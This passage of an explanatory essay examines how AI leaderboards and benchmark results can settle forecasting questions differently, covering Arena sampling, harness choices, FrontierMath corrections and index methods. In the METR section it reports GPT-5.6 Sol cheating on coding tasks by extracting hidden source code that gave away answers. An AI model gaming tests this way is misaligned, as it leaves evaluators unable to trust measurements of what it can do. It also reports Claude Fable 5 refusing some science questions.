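Companies test versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two variants of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B that had performed about equally well in internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059 on Arena, with nine other models between them. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best models is good, and that any substantial gain has to come from a better model. This defence is reasonable for Arena as a measure of preference but weaker for Arena as a measure of capability, because a company that tests 27 versions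 can choose the one Arena's voters like best, which gives it an advantage over a company that tests only one. Collecting new votes on the chosen version won't remove that advantage.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a smaller model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. Both descriptions fit the scores, but a contract that pays on the highest score does so even when the intervals overlap.

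Testing several versions at once may also explain some quick changes at the top of the leaderboard. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google regained it with a new version on the 21st. A contract on which company was leading could have resolved differently if its check date had moved by one day.

### Who gets the votes

Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. One Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily rate for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Appearing more often gives a company more prompts and results to learn from, though it doesn't by itself raise a model's true score. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%.

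The two sides also disagreed about the share that went to open models. LMArena put it at 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues of reporting less than 9%. Much of the disagreement was about labels, because Singh and colleagues listed fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), for a total of 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data to find out how much it could help. As the data's share of the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that this doesn't show a gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. That objection is fair, though Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena. The experiment suggests that training on Arena data can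 improve Arena-style answers without improving much else, but it is weaker evidence of how much any company has gained.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In the best-known case of a misleading rank, Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score that put one of the models, Maverick, in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Singh and colleagues note that Arena did not guarantee at the time that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

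The released Maverick ranked 260th of 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. Its age explains only part of that, because ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 ranked 101st. If a question had asked whether an open-weight model would reach Arena's top three in April 2025, a resolver who checked only the leaderboard could have answered Yes based on a model that nobody could download.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a company that wants a score for a model released early on Arena to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

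Arena has also adopted some of the changes Singh and colleagues asked for. It keeps a public list of retired models and reweights battles to correct for uneven sampling. Since September 2025, if a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. It originally planned to do this only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel.

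But Arena hasn't adopted the recommendation to publish every private result, and it hasn't set a fixed limit on how many versions a company can test privately. Companies may still test as many as Arena's system can handle, and Arena adds only the released model's score to the public board. Models with preliminary scores are still ranked, so such a score could determine how a contract resolves unless the rules exclude it.

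### Dishonest votes

Someone with money on the result might try to influence the votes directly. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studied this without experimenting on the live site, by adding dishonest votes to a simulation built from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models.

Voting for a model whenever it appears is a slow way to raise its rank, because any given model takes part in only about 1% of battles. Min and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that gaining one place this way takes more than 10,000 votes for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one. However, Arena calculates all the scores together, so even a vote between two other models can slightly affect the target model's score. Min and colleagues used this to improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. In one simulation, the small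 model Phi-3-small rose 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes had moved it only one.

Anyone trying this on the real site would still have to recognise anonymous models and get past Arena's filters. Climbing the lower part of the table is also different from taking first place. Min and colleagues tested several defences and concluded that Arena needed stronger ones. They warned Arena in September 2024, before it strengthened its filters the following year. New models often decide the monthly markets, and their scores are probably the easiest to move because they depend on relatively few votes.

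### What a rank is still good for

Question writers have practical reasons to keep using Arena. The rank is public and updated often, and two resolvers who follow the same rules should find the same model at the top. Users keep submitting new prompts, so a company can't memorise the answers as it might with a fixed test. Arena also publishes some of its votes, which Singh et al. and Min et al. both used in their criticism. A false lead would also be hard to maintain, because honest votes keep arriving and anyone trying to outweigh them has to get past Arena's filters.

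People also tend to prefer more capable models when the models differ a lot. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) compared people's blind votes on answers in Estonian with the models' scores on exam questions, and found a correlation of 0.86. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between benchmark scores and user satisfaction for audio models. Neither study used Arena's votes, and the audio study had human ratings for only seven models, so the 95% interval for its correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.98.

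Among the leaders, the relationship can be much weaker. Seven models appear with the same settings in IT之家's text and agent rankings for late November. The correlation between their two scores is 0.46, mostly because Kimi K3.1 Pro is last on both. Without Kimi, it falls to 0.04. This is a tiny sample from near the top of two tables, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. An open model's climb into Arena's top 35 is probably a better sign of capability than a change in first place.

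## Benchmark scores as the bar

A question writer who doesn't want to depend on Arena's voters can use a test with right and wrong answers. The question then usually has the form "Will any model score at least X on benchmark B by date D?" An example is Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved No. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred very hard maths problems, nearly all unpublished.

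The resolver only has to compare the model's score with the threshold, X, which is easy if the model has one score. Often it has several defensible scores, with some above X and some below.

### What a score depends on

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark result as

Y(m, b, v, p, r, j, t) = h_b,v(θ_m,t ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the published score. θ is the ability of model m on date t, which nobody can observe directly. The function h represents version v of benchmark b and converts ability into a score. The score also depends on p, the prompts and software around the model; r, the computing power it may use; and j, the judge or scoring procedure. ε is random error. Costa uses the formula only to keep track of what can change a score and doesn't estimate any of its terms.

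A question worded "at least X on B by D" fixes the benchmark and the deadline but leaves open the version, software, budget and scoring rule. A resolver who accepts every credible report then has to take the highest score anyone has obtained under any combination of these, so each term left open makes Yes more likely.

To give a benchmark score of X one meaning, the question writer has to specify the version of the test, the subset of problems, the harness (the software, tools and settings used to run a model on the test), the number of attempts, the spending limit and who runs the test.

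Question writers often discover these gaps late. In February 2026, the creator of a Manifold question about reaching 80% on FrontierMath clarified that it covered only Tiers 1–3, not the research-level problems in Tier 4.

The number of attempts matters because a model doesn't solve the same problems every time. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, in each of two runs. Only four of the solved problems were the same in both runs, so it solved eight, or 17%, in at least one. A question with a 15% bar would resolve No if it counted a single run and Yes if it counted problems solved in either run.

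Rules on spending differ widely. Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* sets no limit. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which covers results through the end of 2026, requires that an AI system cost no more than people would for the same result. It also rules out automatically grading several answers and keeping the best one, because mathematicians normally have to commit to a single answer.

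Suppose a test has four problems that people could solve for $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 and $10,000, and an AI system solves two of them. The market's rule adds the two lowest costs, whichever two problems the system solved, which gives $3,000. It then adds $2,000, the higher of those two costs, for each unsolved problem, so the system's limit is $7,000. The rule is precise, but somebody still has to estimate what a mathematician would charge for a research problem that may take days.

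Who runs the test can matter just as much. OpenAI reported over 32% on FrontierMath for o3-mini, while Epoch AI's own test gave 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* argued about whether OpenAI's figure counted. In November 2025, the creator of Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* had still not decided whether to use Epoch AI's runs or the highest reported score. If the two ranked different models first, the creator planned to ask someone uninvolved to guess which was really the best.

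### Two harnesses on the same day

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of ARC Prize's test, puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need, so a score of 85% doesn't mean the model solved 85% of the games.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses long histories instead of losing the oldest part. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

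| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

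The question "Will any model score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by 5 September 2026?" resolves No on the Standard harness, where the record was 62.7%, and Yes on the Provider Adapter. Naming ARC Prize's leaderboard as the source wouldn't settle which result counts, because ARC Prize decided to list both there. A spending limit of $20,000 would resolve the question Yes, which its writer might not expect, because it would exclude every Standard run and leave four Provider Adapter runs, all above 98%.

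OpenAI had complained about the harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI argued that its own products use the changed settings, so the official score understated what customers get.

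OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the effect is large. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because it thinks a future general AI should manage without special help. Standard is therefore the better choice for a question about which company is ahead, while the Provider Adapter is more informative about what a model can do in use.

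Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness.

### Whether cheating counts

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

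On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on what it did with such attempts:

- 11.3 hours if they count as failures, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours
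- 71 hours if METR leaves them out, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- over 270 hours if they count as successes

A forecasting question might be "Will METR report a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol?" It would resolve No under the first estimate and Yes under the other two. With a bar of 100 hours, it would resolve Yes only under the third.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so a question that specifies that method resolves No. This is probably the best rule available, but the resulting 11.3-hour estimate may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts instead left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The 270-hour figure is far longer than any task in the test, so it relies on extrapolation.

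METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Most resolution criteria don't cover a source that publishes a number and says in the same post that it isn't robust. Rewording the tasks could also change the result, since METR believes the prompts and instructions affect how often a model cheats.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions for safety reasons, and Anthropic offers an option to pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the testing company Vals AI ran it with this option on. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. If a forecasting question set the bar at 90%, a resolver would have to decide whether two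 models working together count as "a model".

### A corrected test

In the third case, the test changed while the model stayed the same. On 11 May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Version 2 followed on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 problems as corrected and 7 as removed, leaving 43 of the original 50. Two of those are public, so the usual score covers the other 41.

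Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version of FrontierMath ranked the models in a similar order but that all scores were higher. GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35.4% to 72.5%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 13, 2026* (2026) gives the same increase in round numbers. The question "Will GPT-5.5 score at least 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by 30 June 2026?" would resolve No on the old version and Yes on the new one.

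The corrections may not explain the whole rise. The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems and the new one to about 30 of 41, a gain of about a dozen correct answers. Epoch AI corrected twelve Tier 4 problems, so either GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them or it also did better on some unchanged problems on the rerun. With so few problems, each one is worth over two percentage points.

Errors in the problems also limited how high a model could score on the old version. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. If no model could get credit for those 128, the highest possible score was 172 out of 300, or 57%. Tech Jack Solutions lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 52% on the old version, about nine-tenths of that maximum, though it couldn't confirm who had run the test. The same model scored 87.7% on the new version.

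The 85% question at the start of this section may therefore have been nearly impossible to resolve Yes. Forecasters knew some problems might be faulty but underestimated how many. A trader on Manifold assumed 5% were faulty, which meant a model needed about 90% on the rest. With 42% faulty, even a perfect model could have fallen short. The highest achievable score was probably a little above 57%, because some of the faulty problems may still have been solvable.

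Questions that were open during the correction differed in how their rules handled it. The Manifold market on the best Tier 4 score in 2026 uses an updated version if its difficulty is "comparable". The problems are mostly the same, which suggests comparable difficulty, but GPT-5.5's score doubled. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, makes the final decision. If the new version counts and Astra's run was within the cost limit, the 98% in OpenAI's launch announcement falls in the top range, "90% or more". Traders had given that range about a 4% chance after GPT-5.4 came out in the spring. On the old version, the same ceiling calculation for Tier 4 gives 62%, so scores in the top three ranges would probably have been impossible.

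The Manifold question about 80%, by contrast, resolves only on the original benchmark, even if Epoch AI adds problems later. This protects forecasters from a change in difficulty, but it could leave the question without data if Epoch AI tests new models only on version 2. It is also unclear whether a corrected problem still counts as original.

Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covered the period before September 2026. Metaculus resolved the ARC-AGI-2 part at 91 but annulled the Tier 4 part. The correction is a likely reason for the annulment, since a resolver would have had to choose between two sets of scores.

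Smaller changes are easier to miss. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in November 2025 because more and more models were running out. In January 2026 it fixed two problems and adjusted earlier scores. GPT-5.2 Pro got credit for both problems, worth up to four percentage points. A question about the best score at the end of 2025 could have had different answers on 1 January and 1 February 2026, unless its rules said how to handle revisions.

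### Translating scores between versions

Costa tested whether a resolver could convert a score from an old benchmark version to a new one, as part of a wider audit of the public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026. The audit covers 62 models, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, and 12 benchmark versions.

METR had replaced its Time Horizon 1.0 test with version 1.1, and seven models in the audit had results on both. Costa put the horizons on a logarithmic scale and fitted a straight line from old to new. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new test multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so a question writer could convert any bar by multiplying it by that factor. With a slope of 1.206, no single factor would convert every bar. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the old test, it would be about 2.3 times as long on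 the new one, and a 16-fold difference would become 28-fold.

The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the interval only just excludes 1. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models, not seven. The fit also treats the old measurements as exact, although they have wide margins of error.

Whether two tests look equivalent can depend on the scale used for their scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 1.312 in percentages but 0.976 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Because MMLU-Pro has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning, Costa treats the comparison as a stress test, not a way to convert scores.

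The audit also found that 52 of its 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. By a standard measure of concentration, that is equivalent to having fewer than two equally large sources. If METR's tasks or scoring have a flaw, a forecaster who cites all 52 results could repeat the same error in each. None of the 35 open-weight models in the audit has a METR time horizon, so a question about whether an open model will reach a given horizon could go unanswered because METR hasn't tested one.

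These percentages describe Costa's sample, not the whole field. The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the models for a planned analysis of computing power and capability that relied on METR's results, so a different selection would probably give METR a smaller share. Costa wants every dated forecast to name the benchmark version, the exact model, the tools, the judge and the budget. That advice doesn't depend on METR's exact share, and a question writer could use the same list.

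### A fixed score on Arena

Some contracts depend on whether a model reaches a fixed Arena score rather than on who ranks first. Under Kalshi's *AISPIKE*, a contract can pay if a particular model, any model, or any non-proprietary model reaches a given score on the overall leaderboard before a set date. Kalshi checks the leaderboard once a day and can set the required score anywhere from 0 to 10,000.

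Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?* sets the bar at a score of 1550, reached before 2027 with style control off. An undated copy shows Anthropic's Claude at 38%, ChatGPT at 11% and Gemini at 8%. Taken as probabilities, these leave about 43% for another company getting there first or for nobody reaching 1550 in time. DeFi Rate's figures suggest that Gemini 4 Carbon was probably 11 points short in late November 2026.

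Only the gaps between Arena scores have meaning, so a bar of 1550 is less fixed than a bar of 85% on a test. Adding 50 points to every model's score would change none of the predicted results, but it would put Carbon well above 1550. Whoever calculates the scores therefore has to anchor the scale, and each way of doing so can change the leader's score even if the model itself stays the same.

One way is to fix the average. Suppose three models have scores of 1100, 1000 and 900, with the average fixed at 1000. If a fourth model joins with a score of 800, the average falls to 950, and every score has to rise by 50 to restore it. Adding the weaker model therefore raises the leader's score to 1150.

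Another way is to fix the score of one reference model. A leader that wins 90% of its battles against the reference model is 382 points above it. If visitors start asking harder questions and the leader then wins 92%, the gap grows to 424 points. Changes to Arena's mix of prompts, like the one in May 2026, could in principle move scores this way.

A score also means little without the name of the board. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 1665 on Arena's code board, 1495 on its document board and 1307 on its vision board, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Its vision score ranked second, while its higher document score ranked only fifth.

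Luck can also trigger a contract that needs only one high score. Suppose a new model's true score is 1545 and its margin of error is 10 points, like Carbon's in November. There is about a 16% chance that its first published score is 1550 or more. Kalshi would still pay if the score later fell to 1545.

### Rank on a coding test

Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* combines a test score with a rank. It pays on the company whose model has the highest coding average on LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a given date. LiveBench changes its questions over time so that models can't memorise them. If companies tie, the $1 payout is split equally among them, rounded down to a whole cent. In a three-way tie, a Yes on any of the tied companies pays 33 cents and a No pays 67 cents.

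A contract on which company ranks first uses scores from tests with checkable answers, as an "at least X" question does, but only the order of the scores matters. This makes the contract less sensitive to corrections. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a question with a 50% bar could have changed from No to Yes, while a contract on first place would probably have resolved to the same company before and after. Ranking also suits a benchmark that replaces its questions, since a score of 80% may be harder to reach after one update and easier after the next.

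A change to the benchmark can still reverse the order of two models if it favours one of them. Suppose model A scores 80 and 70 on two coding tasks and model B scores 76 and 72, so A leads by 75 to 74 on average. If the benchmark adds a third task on which A scores 60 and B scores 66, B leads by 71.3 to 70. A company can also win this contract without making any progress, if all the scores are mediocre and its own is the highest.

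### Saturation

Like the GPT-4 threshold, a benchmark score used as the bar can fall well behind the frontier before the question closes. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath came out in July 2025, the best model scored 6.25%, or three problems, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 19% in Epoch AI's test. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10%, as The Decoder noted. By spring, a Manifold trader put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%. On the corrected version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September.

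No model that spring would have cleared a 50% bar. By the end of June, Claude Opus 4.8 cleared it with 56.1% on the new version but was 32 points behind Fable 5, so a Yes would no longer have meant that a model was near the best. Part of the rise in scores came from the correction, so the rise exaggerates how quickly the models improved. On ARC-AGI-3, where the harness stayed the same, OpenAI's best Standard score still rose eightfold between July and September 2026.

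The same can happen with Arena scores. In IT之家's table for late November 2026, the tenth-place model scored 1501. A contract on reaching 1500 would by then have identified a top-ten model, while no model had yet reached 1550.

A saturated test also separates the leaders poorly. Astra's 98% on Tier 4 means it solved 40 of 41 problems, so no later model can beat it by more than one problem. A single error in the answer key could decide which company has the highest score. Errors can also hide saturation, as they did in the old version of Tiers 1–3, where a score of 52% left little room for improvement.

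Question writers can delay the problem by asking what the highest score will be instead of setting one bar, as the Manifold market for 2026 does with its eight ranges. But the top range covers all scores of 90% or more, and Astra's reported score was already in it by September.

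## Distance from the leader, and training compute

A fixed bar goes out of date because the frontier keeps moving. A question writer can avoid this by tying the bar to the leader, and counting a model as frontier-level if it meets one of these conditions:

- Top N: the model's place on a named list is N or better.
- Point gap: (leader's score) − (model's score) ≤ k points.
- Lag: (model's release date) − (date a leading model first reached that score) ≤ L months.

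A model can pass one of these rules and fail another. In late May 2026, Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot had released on 20 April, a score of 151.6 on its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's best model on 20 April, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, 6.1 points higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. Under the rule "within seven points of OpenAI's best model", Kimi K2.6 was frontier-level for three days. Its lag stayed at five months, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score in November 2025.

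A top-N rule ignores how far apart the models' scores are. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model on a major* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the open model GLM-5.1 ranked about 27th on Arena's text leaderboard but was only 36 points below the leader. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it should win 45% of its battles against that leader. It would fail a "top 25" rule but pass a "within 50 points" rule.

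If a question uses a lag, its rules must also specify the date on which the measurement ends. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag up to the day the open model comes out, so GLM-5.2's lag stays at 3.4 months. Epoch AI recalculates the lag daily, so it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Under Epoch AI's method, GLM-5.2's lag would have exceeded a five-month limit within two months if no better open model had come out.

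### How an index turns many tests into one score

Point gaps and lags both need a score that covers more than one test. Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It can't simply average them, because few models have taken all the same tests and some tests are much harder than others. *Methodology*, Epoch AI's *Methodology* page for the index, instead uses a formula from educational testing, where students may sit different exams:

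expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model four points below that difficulty should score 42% on WeirdML and 30% on ARC-AGI, while a model four points above it should score 58% and 70%. The same gap in capability can therefore produce a small or large gap in scores, depending on the benchmark.

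Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model gets a score only if at least four of its benchmark results are between 10% and 90%. This could leave a new model off the index for a while, either because nobody has tested it enough or, in principle, because it scores above 90% on too many of the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest open models of spring 2026, still had no score a month after its release.

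The Artificial Analysis index is a simpler measure. It is a weighted average of a model's results on a list of tests, which Artificial Analysis changes between versions. Version 4.1 relied on tests that were hard for 2026 models, so models from 2023 all score near the bottom and their order is mostly noise.

### Gaps that change afterwards

Epoch AI estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together, so a new result for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and therefore other models' scores. Epoch AI warns in its FAQ that a model's score may shift slightly even if the data for that model haven't changed.

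The shifts can be large enough to change a resolution. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.6 in a table from Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis and 142.2 in the May 2026 table. The scale fixes GPT-5 at 150, so DeepSeek-R1's gap to GPT-5 shrank from 10.4 points to 7.8. Under a "within ten points" rule, a resolver would have said No in 2025 and Yes in 2026. New data may not be the only reason for the change, since Epoch AI had also begun to combine results from a model's different reasoning settings.

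Epoch AI may also change the two models that fix the scale. If it set GPT-5 at 160 and left Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, every gap would grow by 50%, so an eight-point gap would become twelve points. A lag measured in months would stay the same, because it depends only on which model scored higher and when.

A new version of an averaged index can have a larger effect. Suppose a closed model scores 96, 80 and 40 on three equally weighted tests and an open model scores 94, 74 and 24. Their averages are 72 and 64, a gap of 8. A new version then replaces the first test, which both models have nearly mastered, with a harder one on which they score 30 and 10. The averages become 50 and 36, and the gap grows to 14 even though neither model has changed.

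Lags have a different weakness, in that a small difference in score can change them by months. Suppose the only closed models were three from Epoch AI's table: Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025), GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2, 11 December) and Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3, 5 February 2026). An open model released on 1 June with a score of 153.4 would have a lag of 6.4 months. With a score of 154.3, its lag would be 3.8 months. That 0.9-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, as Gemini 3 Pro's 90% interval runs from 150.8 to 161.4.

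### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points, but it varied a lot. At one stage the open model Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

For January to May 2026, open models' average lag was four months and their average gap was 8 points (interval 7 to 11). This is weak evidence that they had fallen further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed its method, averaging over days instead of scores.

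The four-month figure also depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI re-estimates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months. A question asking whether the average lag was under five months could therefore resolve either way on the same data, depending on the definition used.

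Epoch AI thinks its estimates may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. This may be because their developers tune them more aggressively for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the post also says that people who run private tests on open models often use outside hosting companies, and if those companies run the models badly, the gap looks larger than it is.

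CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a larger difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with closed models from two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, some of them private, it was about level with GPT-5, from eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it didn't pick tests because DeepSeek did badly on them.

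The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on cyber tasks only, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The lag on its short tasks fell between the other two lags.

| Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro is about level with | Lag | Three-month rule | Six-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months | Yes | Yes |
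| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | No | Yes |
| CAISI's five subject areas | GPT-5 | 8 months | No | No |

On AISI's tests, the same model counts as frontier-level if the limit is six months behind the leader, but not if it is three. Changing the tests matters as much as changing the limit, because a question with a six-month limit would resolve Yes on DeepSeek's benchmarks and No on CAISI's.

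AISI estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier given a lag of four to eight months for general capability, based on other people's data. The newer estimate comes from two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. It got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older, in a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as poor cyber skills.

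On cyber tasks too, a short lag can go with a large gap in capability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 and before GLM-5.2, and were some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on the short tasks, but both jumps happened in those four months. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model on cyber when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The lag is probably more useful than the gap to people defending a network, since they can use it to estimate how long they have before attackers can download a model that does what closed models can do today. It is only a rough guide, because AISI doesn't claim that open models will match the April jumps as quickly.

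### OpenAI's open model and the top 35

A top-N rule can be far from the idea behind it. Metaculus' question about OpenAI's open model, for example, replaced "powerful" with a place in Arena's top 35. An earlier draft, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an open-source language model that ranks in the top* (2025), already included the top-35 threshold on 2 July 2025. The version that Metaculus opened on 18 July dropped the word "language" and moved the scheduled resolution from 6 to 15 October.

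OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August, before the deadline, so the answer depended on the model's Arena rank. It is unclear how Metaculus resolved the question. But a place in the top 35 would not have made gpt-oss-120b frontier-level by the other definitions. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table it scored 140.8, below OpenAI's o1 (142.8), which was more than seven months older. GPT-5, released two days after gpt-oss-120b, scored 9.2 points higher. On these scores, gpt-oss-120b would fail both a six-month rule and an eight-point rule, although the interval around its score is wide, from 135 to 148.

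A model's rank also depends on what counts as one entry. Epoch AI's October 2025 table gave each reasoning setting its own row, so GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and o4-mini each appeared at least twice above DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring open model. DeepSeek-R1 was about 17th if every row counts, 13th if each model counts once, and fifth if each company counts once.

The same thing can happen on Arena, where Google had the top three places in late November 2026 with three versions of Gemini 4. If a company adds ten variants that rank above an open model in 30th place, the open model drops to 40th without losing any votes. Rank (UB) doesn't prevent this, because it also counts models, not companies. In the Metaculus question, OpenAI's closed models took up places in the top 35, where its open model had to rank. A question writer who wants to know how many rivals are ahead should count only the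 best model from each company.

### Ninety-one days in first place

The FutureSearch question is whether an open-weight model will be the single top-ranked model on a major combined leaderboard for at least 25% of the days in 2027. The main reference is the Artificial Analysis index. A day when an open-weight model ties for first counts as half a day.

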